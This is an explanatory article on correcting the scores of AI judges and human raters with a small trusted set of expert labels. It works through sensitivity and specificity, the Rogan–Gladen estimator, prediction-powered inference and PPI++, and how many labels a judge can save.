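# Calibrating AI evaluators and human raters against a trusted subset of judgements

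## Trusted labels, untrusted judgements and what calibration corrects

People who build or study AI systems often have thousands of outputs to grade, such as answers to questions, pieces of code, summaries and replies to dangerous requests. Experts grade these well, but they are slow and expensive, so most of the work goes to a cheaper evaluator, which may be a second AI model, called a *judge*, or a hired person, called a *rater*. Cheap evaluators' mistakes tend to follow a pattern. For example, a judge may pass nearly everything, mark too harshly, or favour long answers. Calibration against a trusted subset is a family of methods for finding the pattern and allowing for it. An expert grades a small share of the outputs that the cheap evaluator has also graded, and the differences between the two sets of grades show how the cheap evaluator is likely to err on the rest.

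Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen a population with an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes its correction for AI judges from a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for screening tests in 1978.

A *trusted label* is a judgement treated as correct for the purpose at hand. An *untrusted judgement* is a cheap one whose errors nobody has measured yet. The *calibration set* is the set of items that have both, and the *raw score* is the uncorrected average of the untrusted judgements.

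### What makes a label trusted

Trusted labels mostly require expertise and time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work from OpenAI, the graders came from the relevant occupation, and the experts on the project had an average of 14 years of experience. They ranked pieces of work without knowing who or what produced them, and each comparison took over an hour. At that pace, 200 comparisons take about five working weeks, and 10,000 take about five years. The team also trained an automated grader, which was faster and cheaper and agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so even their labels leave some room for doubt.

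Trusted labels can come from an instrument. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) treats body mass index as a cheap prediction of body fat and an X-ray scan as the trusted measurement. Trusted labels can also come from an answer key, or a rubric that works like one. *MKA* (2026) is a benchmark of professional tasks whose criteria cover computed values, required fields and explicit formats, and human experts agreed almost unanimously on these. When people disagree, adjudication can resolve the differences. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people independently graded the same 125 items. On the random sample, they agreed in 92.7% of the cases where both gave a definite grade. The adjudicated grades then served as a check on the automated grader.

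Whether a label can be trusted depends on the question it is used to answer. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI models repair faults in open-source software, grades each repair by running tests on it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of the software whether they would accept repairs that had passed. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate, even after adjusting for their strictness (they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged). The test result is therefore a trusted label for whether a repair passes the tests, but when the question is whether a project would accept the repair, it is an untrusted judgement and the maintainer's decision is the trusted one.

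Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests taken from real projects can reject valid work, because developers wrote them to check one specific change rather than every acceptable solution.

The role of human graders also varies by project. *ProactBench* (2026) checks its AI judge against crowd workers, while in other projects the crowd workers' own judgements need checking.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the raw score

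Suppose a developer wants to know what share of its model's 10,000 answers is correct. The true accuracy is 0.60, but the developer does not know this. An AI judge passes or fails every answer, and an expert labels 200 of them chosen at random. The choice has to be random because the 200 represent the full set. If the expert picked out doubtful cases instead, the judge would look less accurate than it is across all 10,000.

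Two rates describe how the judge errs. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly good items that it passes, here 0.9. *Specificity* is the share of truly bad items that it rejects, here 0.7. Lee and colleagues use a judge with these same rates, and 200 trusted labels, in their simulations. On average, the 10,000 verdicts then fall out like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
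| Truly correct | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Truly incorrect | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,600 | 3,400 | 10,000 |

The judge passes 6,600 answers, so the raw score is 0.66. It wrongly passes 1,200 answers and wrongly rejects 600, and the 600 extra passes make the score six points too high. The developer sees only the bottom row. The 200 expert labels add a small, noisy version of the four inner cells, with roughly 108, 12, 24 and 56 answers in them.

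It would be natural to conclude that this judge is lenient and that its scores are about six points too high. But the size of the error, and even its direction, depend on the model under test. Write A for the true accuracy. The judge passes 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones, so on average

raw score = 0.9 × A + 0.3 × (1 − A) = 0.30 + 0.60 × A.

At A = 0.75, the raw score is also 0.75. Of 10,000 answers, the judge wrongly fails 750 and wrongly passes 750, so the errors cancel and the score is correct even though 1,500 verdicts are wrong. Below 0.75, the judge wrongly passes more answers than it wrongly fails, so the raw score is too high, and a model with a true accuracy of 0.30 gets 0.48. Above 0.75, it wrongly fails more than it wrongly passes, so the score is too low, and a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 gets 0.84. A developer who had learned to subtract six points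 from raw scores would report 0.78 for that last model, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.84. For any judge that makes some errors but does better than guessing, the raw score equals the true accuracy when A is (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of (1 − specificity) and (1 − sensitivity).

The 0.60 that multiplies A is *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. (It equals the true accuracy in this example only by coincidence.) *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J, provided the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. Models with true accuracies of 0.60 and 0.70 score 0.66 and 0.72, so a true gap of ten points shrinks to six. A judge with a J of 1 is perfect, while one with a J of 0 provides no information, because it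 passes good and bad answers equally often and gives every model the same score. A judge with a negative J would do better with its verdicts reversed.

Real judges can be much more lopsided than the one in the example. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. A judge with exactly those two rates has a J of 0.21.

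### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Statisticians divide the error of an estimate into two parts. *Bias* is the difference between the truth and the estimate's average value over many repetitions of the same exercise. *Variance* measures how much the estimate changes from one repetition to the next. More data reduces the variance but not the bias.

In the example, the raw score from 10,000 verdicts is precise but wrong, landing within about one point of 0.66 in 95% of repetitions. Having the judge grade another 90,000 answers would only narrow the spread around 0.66. Because of this kind of bias, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy in simulations by Lee and colleagues, except at a few accuracy values. The share of correct answers among the 200 expert labels is unbiased, but it could easily fall anywhere from 0.53 to 0.67. *Efficient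 Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the statistician's task as combining the two sets, since the small one alone gives high variance and the large one alone gives bias.

Averaging many judgements reduces random error, which is too high as often as too low, but it doesn't remove systematic error, which leans one way. The difference is easier to see in marks on a scale than in pass/fail verdicts. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven AI models mark student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. On average, GPT-6 Sol's marks were 48 points out of 100 below the assistants' marks, and Claude Opus 5.5's were 41 points below. The average size of GPT-6 Sol's error was also 48 points, so it must have marked practically every project too low. Random error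 was small by comparison. When a model graded the same submission three times, in a part of the study that used AI-written submissions instead of student projects, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average.

The harsh graders were still useful. Opus 5.5's marks had a correlation of 0.74 with the assistants' marks, the highest of the seven. Adding 41 points to each would match the assistants' average and preserve a fairly good ordering. Claude Haiku 4.5's marks were only 6 points too low on average, but their correlation was 0.46, which adding a constant cannot improve. The assistants may have been too generous, and the models worked from a slightly different rubric, but if the aim is to mark as the course does, the assistants' marks are the trusted labels.

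Asking the same judge again helps little, because the judge mostly repeats its mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes over repeated runs of a small model on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. Accuracy was 46.3% with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Different judges can also share a fault. In the work of Jain and colleagues, a majority vote of all 14 models caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Salerno and colleagues make the same criticism of body mass index. The index is misleading for whole groups, such as athletes, and errors of that kind need not average out across a population, although its defenders argue that individual errors do.

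### Four things called calibration

A trusted subset has at least four uses, and writers call all of them calibration.

The kind of calibration closest to the example corrects an average. The developer uses the 200 labels to estimate the judge's errors and adjusts the raw score of 0.66 to about 0.60, with a valid margin of error. This doesn't change any individual verdict, so the judge is still wrong about the same 1,800 of the 10,000 answers.

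That does not help someone who has to act on each verdict, for example by returning a mark to a student. Here calibration means correcting or withholding individual verdicts. If the trusted labels show that a judge is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the developer can lower the stated confidence or send doubtful cases to a person. Success at the first task is weak evidence of success at this one. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) audited AI judges against workers' ratings. Recalibration cut the average bias to 0.003 or less in every set-up the paper classes as near-complete, yet the recalibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Some of that variation is noise in the workers' own ratings, which no judge could predict. But a constant fitted to the labels, with no input from the judge, matched the overall share of acceptable ratings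 about as well as the calibrated judge did.

With several evaluators, trusted labels can also determine how much weight each one gets. A company that employs raters can mix *gold questions*, items with known answers, into their work and give more weight to the raters who get them right. The same issue arises with panels of AI judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) examines whether to keep a whole panel or only its most accurate members when labels are available to calibrate them.

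The developer might also use the 6,600 passed answers to train the next model, as examples of good answers. If so, 1,200 of the examples, or 18%, are wrong. The developer can tell from the true average of 0.60 that the judge passed too many answers, but not which ones. To correct the training data, the developer has to change the labels themselves or how much they influence what the model learns. Any mistake left in place may reappear in the model's behaviour.

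Each of the four uses changes a score, a verdict, a weight or a label. Reporting an agreement rate changes none of these, though it is common practice and is sometimes also called calibration. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that its judges matched human experts on 89% and 92% of items for two of its three measures, and cites this as support for using them on the whole benchmark. *ProactBench* describes its judge as "calibrated well enough" for comparing aggregate pass rates, based on moderate agreement with crowd workers. Both checks are worth making, but they leave the raw scores uncorrected. The judge in the running example agrees with the truth on 82% of answers. When the true accuracy is 0.60, a judge with that agreement rate could produce any raw score from 0.42 to 0.78, depending on how many of its mistakes are correct answers marked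 wrong and how many are wrong answers marked correct.

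## Correcting an average score with a trusted sample

In the running example, the developer wants to recover the true accuracy of 0.60 from a raw score of 0.66. One option is to ignore the judge and report the share of correct answers among the 200 expert labels. The *standard error* of that estimate, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 0.035, and a 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way. A correction that uses the judge therefore has to remove the judge's bias, and it should also be more precise than the labels alone.

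### Inverting the judge's error rates

The oldest correction runs the judge's errors backwards. It starts from the misclassification equation, which in the running example came to 0.30 + 0.60 × A, where A is the true accuracy. For any judge, on average,

raw score = sensitivity × A + (1 − specificity) × (1 − A).

Solving for A gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

A = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

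The denominator is Youden's J. In the example, the formula gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.60. It also recovers the true accuracy of 0.90 for the model with a raw score of 0.84, since (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.90.

This correction is exact given the judge's true sensitivity and specificity, but the developer has to estimate them. Sensitivity is estimated from the 120 or so correct answers in the calibration set, and specificity from the 80 or so incorrect ones. The method assumes that the judge has the same two rates on the labelled answers as on all the others, but it still works if the share of correct answers changes between calibration and use.

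The estimator's weak point is the division by J, which multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/J and leaves the estimate undefined when J is zero. Chance can also push the result outside the possible range. For example, a raw score of 0.25 from this judge would give an accuracy of −0.08. The estimator is also biased when there are few labels. Lee and colleagues show that its bias falls below that of the raw score once the calibration set is large enough, and that the size required rises steeply as the judge's accuracy approaches chance. Their formula gives a threshold of about 4 labels for a judge that is right 80% of the time on both good and bad items, and about 110 for one that is right 55% of the time on both.

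A corrected score also needs a margin of error that allows for the uncertainty in the two rates. Lee and colleagues build theirs on this approximation, in which n is the number of verdicts and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad items with labels:

variance = [raw score × (1 − raw score) / n + (1 − A)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + A² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J².

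The three terms in the bracket are the uncertainty in the raw score, in the specificity and in the sensitivity. In the example they are about 0.00002, 0.00042 and 0.00027. The 10,000 verdicts contribute only 3% of the variance, so collecting more of them would barely reduce the standard error. Dividing by J² nearly triples the total, which gives a standard error of 0.044 and a 95% interval from about 0.51 to 0.69.

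Lee and colleagues add a safeguard for small samples. If a judge rejects all 12 bad items in a calibration set, its estimated specificity is exactly 1, and the term for uncertainty in that estimate becomes zero. Before computing the interval, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each of the two rates. They also make a similar adjustment to the raw score and shift the interval's centre slightly.

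They simulated the running example's judge at 21 values of the true accuracy between 0 and 1. Each simulation used 1,000 verdicts and a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad items, and they repeated it 10,000 times for each value. The interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every value.

They also tested it on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. They estimated how often each of six models wins, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the users' votes as trusted labels. In each of 100 trials, they picked a random 10% of the votes for calibration and tested on the rest. Depending on the model, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were wide, with average lengths between 0.18 and 0.27. At the upper end, a model that wins half of its comparisons would get an interval from about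 0.37 to 0.63.

A corrected score can have a valid interval and still be less precise than the human labels alone. When Lee and colleagues measured seven judges on this benchmark, none was accurate enough for the corrected score to have lower variance than the human votes alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval. The running example has the same problem, because 0.044 is worse than the 0.035 the developer gets from the 200 labels without any judge.

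### Adding the average gap

In 2023, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, in *Prediction-powered inference*, proposed a framework that does not estimate the judge's error rates at all. For an average score, *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) comes down to one addition:

corrected score = raw score + average of (trusted label − judge's verdict) over the calibration set.

A pass or a correct answer counts as 1, and a fail or an incorrect answer as 0. In a typical sample of 200, the expert accepts 120 answers and the judge passes 132. The average gap is therefore 0.60 − 0.66 = −0.06, and the corrected score is 0.66 − 0.06 = 0.60.

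This correction resembles the earlier flat deduction of six points, which gave wrong results, but here the developer measures the gap afresh on the answers of the model under test. For the model with an accuracy of 0.90, the average gap would be +0.06.

PPI is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the developer picks the labelled answers at random. A random sample has, on average, the same share of correct answers and the same share of passes as the full set. Over many repetitions, the gap in the calibration set therefore averages out to the true accuracy minus the raw score, and adding this gap to the raw score gives the true accuracy. For example, if a judge passes everything, its raw score is 1, the average gap is the experts' acceptance rate minus 1, and the sum is the experts' acceptance rate. A judge that tosses a coin also gives an unbiased result, although a noisy one.

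The precision depends on how much the gap varies from item to item. In the example, the gap is −1 for the 12% of answers that the judge wrongly passes, +1 for the 6% that it wrongly rejects, and 0 for the other 82%. Its variance is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.176, compared with 0.24 for the expert's labels themselves. With 200 labels, the standard error is 0.030, compared with 0.035 using the expert's labels alone. The average size of the gap doesn't affect the precision. If a grader marked every project exactly 48 points too low, the gap's variance would be zero, and a single trusted label would correct the average perfectly.

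The standard error of the corrected average needs to include the uncertainty in the six-point correction. If a developer subtracts the six points and then treats the 10,000 adjusted verdicts as expert verdicts, the estimate is still centred correctly, but its standard error comes out at about 0.005, one sixth of the real value.

#### When the guarantee fails

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind PPI. The labelled and unlabelled items must come from the same population, the judge must be able to grade all of them, and the judge must have been built without the labelled items.

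The last rule is easy to break without noticing. Suppose the developer reads the expert's 200 labels and rewrites the judge's instructions to make it agree with the expert more often. The gaps on those 200 answers are now smaller than on the other 9,800, so the correction is too small. If the judge ends up agreeing with every label, the average gap is zero and PPI returns the raw score. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping". In their test on house prices predicted from satellite images, double-dipping produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often. The developer can avoid this by tuning the judge on one set of labels and correcting the score with another.

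Failing to select the labelled items at random is worse, because the average of the labels can then be biased even without a judge. When Song and colleagues made an item's chance of being labelled depend on what its label would be, every method they tried was biased, including the plain average of the labels.

The developer can also give items different chances of selection, as long as the developer sets and records those chances. *Design-based supervised learning*, a method that social scientists developed for texts labelled by language models, divides each item's gap by the item's chance of selection. For example, the developer might send the expert 10% of the answers that look doubtful and 1% of the rest. Each gap among the doubtful answers then counts 10 times and each of the other gaps 100 times, and the weighted total is again unbiased. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over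 LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, chose PPI over this method for the software package evalstats, partly because earlier work had found design-based supervised learning to be inconsistent, for unknown reasons.

### How much weight to give the judge

PPI uses the judge's verdicts at full strength even when they are nearly worthless. If the judge in the example tossed a coin, the gap would have a variance of 0.49 and the standard error would be 0.049, well above that of the labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by putting a weight, written λ, on the verdicts:

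corrected score = average trusted label + λ × (judge's pass rate on all items − judge's pass rate on labelled items).

With λ = 1 this is PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the average of the labels. The bracket is the difference between the judge's average score on the labelled answers and its average on all answers. If the judge passes 69% of the labelled answers but only 66% of all answers, the expert's sample was probably a little better than the full set, and the estimate should come down. The bracket averages zero across random samples, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased.

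The choice of λ affects only the variance, so the best value is the one that makes the variance smallest. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for this value for pass/fail verdicts. When unlabelled items are plentiful, the best λ is the share of passed answers that are correct minus the share of rejected answers that are correct. In the example, 5,400 of the 6,600 passed answers (82%) and 600 of the 3,400 rejected answers (18%) are correct, so the best λ is 0.64, and the standard error falls to 0.027. For the coin-tossing judge, the two shares are equal, so λ is 0 and the estimate uses the labels alone.

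The developer estimates the weight λ from the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with enough data, the resulting estimate is essentially never worse than one from PPI or the labels alone. With very few labels, the estimated weight is unreliable.

#### Why the standard errors come out in this order

When both rates are estimated from the calibration set, the Rogan–Gladen estimator equals the formula above with λ = 1/J, which is 1.67 in the example. All four estimates therefore differ only in λ, their weight on the judge. The variance is lowest at λ = 0.64 and rises with the square of the distance from that value. The distance is 0.36 for PPI, 0.64 for the labels alone, and 1.03 for Rogan–Gladen.

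Two unlucky samples show what the weight does. In the first, 130 of the 200 labelled answers are correct instead of the expected 120, and the judge makes mistakes at its usual rates. In the second, 120 are correct, but the judge wrongly passes 30 of the 80 incorrect answers instead of the expected 24. The two samples are about equally unusual, and in both the judge passes 138 of the 200 answers, or 69%.

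| | Labels alone | PPI++ | PPI | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the judge (λ) | 0 | 0.64 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Standard error with 200 labels | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.044 |
| Estimate when the sample has too many correct answers | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Estimate when the judge wrongly passes too many | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The true value is 0.60 in both rows of estimates. Having too many correct answers in the sample does not affect Rogan–Gladen, because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's two rates. Its estimate is off when those rates are measured wrongly, and dividing by J enlarges the error. The average of the labels ignores the judge, so it avoids this problem, but it is too high when the sample has too many correct answers. We cannot tell from a single sample which problem has occurred, so the best weight is a compromise based on how often each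 one occurs.

Chen and colleagues proved that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples whenever the labels are a random sample and the judge is better than guessing, except that the two are equal for a perfect judge. PPI does better because its weight is closer to the best λ. The best λ is a difference between two shares, so it can't exceed 1. PPI's weight is exactly 1, and Rogan–Gladen's, 1/J, can't be less than 1. Chen and colleagues also proved that, for pass/fail judgements, no standard estimator can have a lower variance in large samples than PPI++ with the best weight. Maximum likelihood, which finds the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed counts most probable, does equally well.

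PPI has no such guarantee against using the labels alone. The variance formula that Song and colleagues give implies that, with plentiful unlabelled items, PPI helps only if the best weight is above one half. For a lenient judge, it can easily be lower. The models that Jain and colleagues tested typically passed 96% of valid feedback and caught 25% of invalid feedback, and about 92.5% of the feedback in their data was valid. If a judge has these rates, 94% of the comments it passes are valid, but so are 66% of those it rejects, so the best weight is only 0.28. Compared with using the labels alone, PPI would have a standard error 16% larger, and Rogan–Gladen would have one four times as large. PPI++ would reduce the standard error, but only by 3%.

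The differences were similar in Chen and colleagues' simulations, which used 2,000 items, between 20 and 200 labels, and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time on good and bad items. When the judge was right 60% of the time on both, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. Chen and colleagues then used votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models, with 10% of the votes as trusted labels and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen (most of the possible range), 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI, and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++.

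Even with PPI++, the judges seem to have added little or nothing to the votes. Each calibration set had only 41 to 49 votes, and by the textbook formula that many votes alone would give a 90% interval about 0.25 wide. The judges were weak, with estimated values of J between 0.14 and 0.46.

Lee and colleagues know that Rogan–Gladen can have higher variance, but they recommend it because it is robust to changes in the share of good items. A developer who can draw the labelled answers at random from those being scored does not need that robustness, so PPI++ is the better choice in that case.

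A single weight treats each step on a rating scale as equally informative. If a rating of 2 means nearly the same as a 1, while a 3 means something far better, it is more efficient to estimate the average trusted value for each rating separately. In Chen and colleagues' simulation of such a case, every correction kept its coverage, and estimating the values separately gave narrower intervals than PPI++.

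### Several judges, bounded error rates and ranked results

Jain and colleagues extended the misclassification equation to many judges at once. In their study, the 14 judges had also written the feedback, so the pass rates form a table with 196 entries, one for each pairing of a writer and a judge. Each entry should satisfy the equation, with A now the share of the writer's comments that are valid. There are 42 unknowns, made up of one share of valid comments for each writer and two error rates for each judge. A regression finds the values that best fit the table, with a penalty for departing from what human labels show. Without any labels, the method's error was 15.8 percentage points, because judges that are all lenient can agree on the wrong answer. With labels for one writer's comments, it matched the best voting rule, which rejects a comment if at least 4 of the 14 judges do. With labels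 for five writers, the error on a sixth was 1.2 points.

The paper calls this figure the maximum error, but it is an average over six tests, each of which held out a different writer, so it shouldn't be read as a worst case. The true shares were close together, at 92.8% to 95.4% for five of the writers and 86.5% for the other. Guessing that each writer matches the average of the other five, without using any judges, would be wrong by 2.3 points on average. The regression is more accurate than that, but it requires a lot of labelling. Five labelled datasets contained roughly 5,000 comments, and labelling the five that the team added to an existing one took about 200 hours. The method is worthwhile when those labels already exist and new models keep arriving, provided that each judge's error rates stay the same from one writer to the next, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption.

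A different approach accepts a small bias in exchange for less variance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, fit the accuracy and the judge's two error rates by maximum likelihood, but keep each error rate within a range that the labels make plausible. This is the middle 75% of the range of uncertainty around the rate. In the running example, the sensitivity would have to lie between about 0.86 and 0.92 and the specificity between about 0.64 and 0.75. The bounds tighten as labels accumulate.

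On real data, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which means typical errors up to about 5% smaller. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The theory is less reassuring, since Shen and colleagues analyse only error rates fixed at a single value. If that value is wrong, the resulting bias does not shrink as data accumulate, so the unconstrained fit is more accurate once there are enough data. Their analysis also doesn't account for using the same labels both to set the bounds and to fit the model.

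Search results need another adaptation because people label individual documents, while the score is calculated for a whole query. Precision@4, for instance, is the share of relevant documents among the top four results. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, has the judge estimate the probability that each top result is relevant, converts these probabilities into an expected precision for the query, and applies PPI++ to the queries. On a shopping benchmark with 30 human annotations and 60,000 queries graded by Claude 3 Sonnet, the standard error of Precision@4 fell from 4.45 to 3.50 points. Grading 3,000 queries would have worked almost as well as grading 60,000, because nearly all of the remaining error came from the 30 annotations.

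Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a working search system with 100 human labels, and a live test with customers confirmed the ranking. The judge's raw scores had failed to separate the versions. Divekar attributes this to an upward bias that affected all three scores equally. But an equal shift would leave the differences between the scores unchanged. A low J seems a more likely cause, because it shrinks those differences.

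### What fifteen labels can bear

Arawjo's evalstats package applies PPI++ to comparisons between versions of an AI system. In one demonstration, a student has built a program that gives people feedback after practice job interviews and wants to know whether a set of plain-writing rules improves it. For each of 60 interviews, an AI judge gives the feedback written with and without the rules a score out of 25. The raw scores show no clear difference, with the plain-writing version 0.08 points lower on average (95% interval −1.15 to 0.98). The student then grades 15 pieces of feedback from each version without knowing which version they came from. After these grades are used to correct the judge's scores, the plain-writing version is 1.43 points ahead (interval 0.53 to 2.32).

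The judge had been giving longer feedback higher scores, and the rules made the feedback shorter. The student did not need to discover this, because PPI++ corrected for the difference between the two versions in how far the judge's grades were from the student's. A routine check of agreement would not have revealed the problem. The judge's agreement with the student was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the student could easily have relied on the judge's scores without correcting them.

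The data are synthetic. Arawjo built in a true improvement of 1.5 points and a preference for length that would nearly hide it, so readers can see how lucky the student was. Over 60 random draws, the corrected difference averaged 1.46 points, while the uncorrected one averaged 0.24. But the correction reversed the verdict in only about 63% of the draws, so a student with the same judge and the same number of labels would have missed the right conclusion more than a third of the time.

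Fifteen labels per version gave this example a reasonable chance of success because the effect was large and both versions gave feedback on the same interviews, which cancelled out differences in difficulty. Marks out of 25 also carry more information than a pass or fail. In the running example, 15 labels would give PPI++ a 95% interval of about ±19 points, and Rogan–Gladen would have to estimate the judge's specificity from about six incorrect answers.

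Small samples can also hide the judge's errors entirely. A judge that is wrong on 10% of items has a one-in-five chance of agreeing with the expert on all 15. The gap between them is then zero on every item, so PPI returns the raw score and adds nothing to its margin of error. Arawjo suggests that researchers who see perfect agreement add two imaginary items for each version, one that the judge scores too high and one that it scores too low, and disclose this. The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 per version.

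In a second demonstration, which uses real data, the correction removes a difference instead of revealing one. Six AI judges scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained raters had marked every essay and found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47), but a standard test on the judges' average scores did find one (p = 0.0002). With 30 trusted labels per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the exercise with 300 random choices of which essays to label. The corrected analysis led to a false finding in 3.7% of them, the same rate as an analysis of the trusted labels alone.

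## How many trusted labels a judge can save, and which items to label

In the running example, PPI++ cut the standard error from 0.035 to 0.027 with the same 200 expert labels. Without the judge, the developer would need about 325 labels for that precision. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calls the ratio of these two label counts, here about 1.6, the *sample efficiency factor*. The judge saves no labels when the factor is 1 and is worth as much as doubling the labels when it is 2.

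### What determines the factor

The factor depends on r, the correlation between the trusted labels and the judge's verdicts. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in the labels that a straight-line prediction from the verdicts accounts for. With the best weight on the judge, PPI++ has a factor of at most

1 / (1 − r²),

and it reaches this ceiling when verdicts are unlimited. For pass/fail verdicts,

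r² = A × (1 − A) × J² / [raw score × (1 − raw score)].

In the example this is 0.24 × 0.36 / 0.2244, or about 0.385, so the ceiling is 1.63. The verdicts account for about 38.5% of the variation, and only more labels can reduce the error that comes from the rest. The developer's 10,000 verdicts already give a factor of 1.61, so another million would raise it only to about 1.63.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same relationship into a planning tool. The developer first works out how many labels the study would need without a judge, written n*. With N verdicts from the judge, the number of labels needed is then

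N × (1 − r²) / (N / n* − r²).

If n* is 200, the running example's judge reduces the number of labels needed to 153 with 400 verdicts, 134 with 1,000 and 124 with 10,000. The number can never fall below n* × (1 − r²), which is 123 here. A better judge saves more labels. At an r² of 0.7, 2,000 verdicts reduce the requirement from 200 labels to 65. At an r² of 0.1, 200 verdicts reduce a requirement of 100 labels to 95, and doubling the verdicts only reduces it to about 92.

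The developer needs a value for r² before collecting the labels used to estimate it. Kim suggests a pilot study and warns that an overestimate leaves the main study with too few labels. With 30 pilot labels, the estimate of r² for the running example's judge could easily be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. A developer who got 0.6 would plan for 81 labels and end up with the precision of about 130 labels instead of 200. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value, or checking how the required number of labels changes over a plausible range of r².

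### Why a judge that is no better than the model saves at most half

An unbiased formula that uses only the verdicts and labels can't raise the limit on how many labels a judge can save. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ is optimal for pass/fail verdicts in large samples, and Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat it, whatever the number of labels. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be, given how much information the data carry about the unknowns. The unknowns here are the true accuracy and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Unlimited verdicts fix the pass rate exactly, but many combinations of the three unknowns give the same pass rate, and only labels can distinguish them. The bound equals the variance of PPI++. This result doesn't rule out gains from biased methods, such as the bounded fit of Shen and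 colleagues, or from methods that look at the content of the items.

Their main theorem covers a judge whose verdicts are right no more often than the answers of the model under test, which is common when a developer evaluates a new, stronger model. If such a judge is right at least half the time, r² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge makes 100 mistakes. The most useful judge with that many mistakes rejects all 100 incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 100 correct ones. The 800 answers it passes are all correct, so their labels have no variance. Half of the 200 answers it rejects are correct, so their labels have a variance of 0.25. Averaged over all 1,000 answers, the remaining variance is 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the verdicts. The judge can therefore reduce the number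 of trusted labels needed by a factor of 0.09 / 0.05, or 1.8.

The proof implies a tighter limit of twice the model's accuracy. The factor can therefore approach 2 only when the model is almost perfect, and it cannot exceed 1.4 for a model that is right 70% of the time.

A judge's usefulness also changes with the model it grades. In the running example, the judge grades 82% of the answers correctly for a model with an accuracy of 0.60, so the limit of two doesn't apply, but the factor is still only 1.63. For a model with an accuracy of 0.90, the same judge grades 88% correctly, so the limit applies, and the factor falls to 1.32.

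Dorner and colleagues computed the ceiling for real judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they marked the other models against the judge's own answers instead of the answer key. The factor stayed below 2, and often well below, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, they compared GPT-4's preferences with the majority votes of experts. The factor came close to 2 for some of the six models but never reached it.

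Replacing the judge's pass or fail verdicts with graded scores helped a little. On MMLU, using the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave to each answer raised the factor for every model. The factor slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which is about five percentage points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge. The limit of two also holds for PPI with graded scores, provided that the judge is still no more accurate than the model after recalibration.

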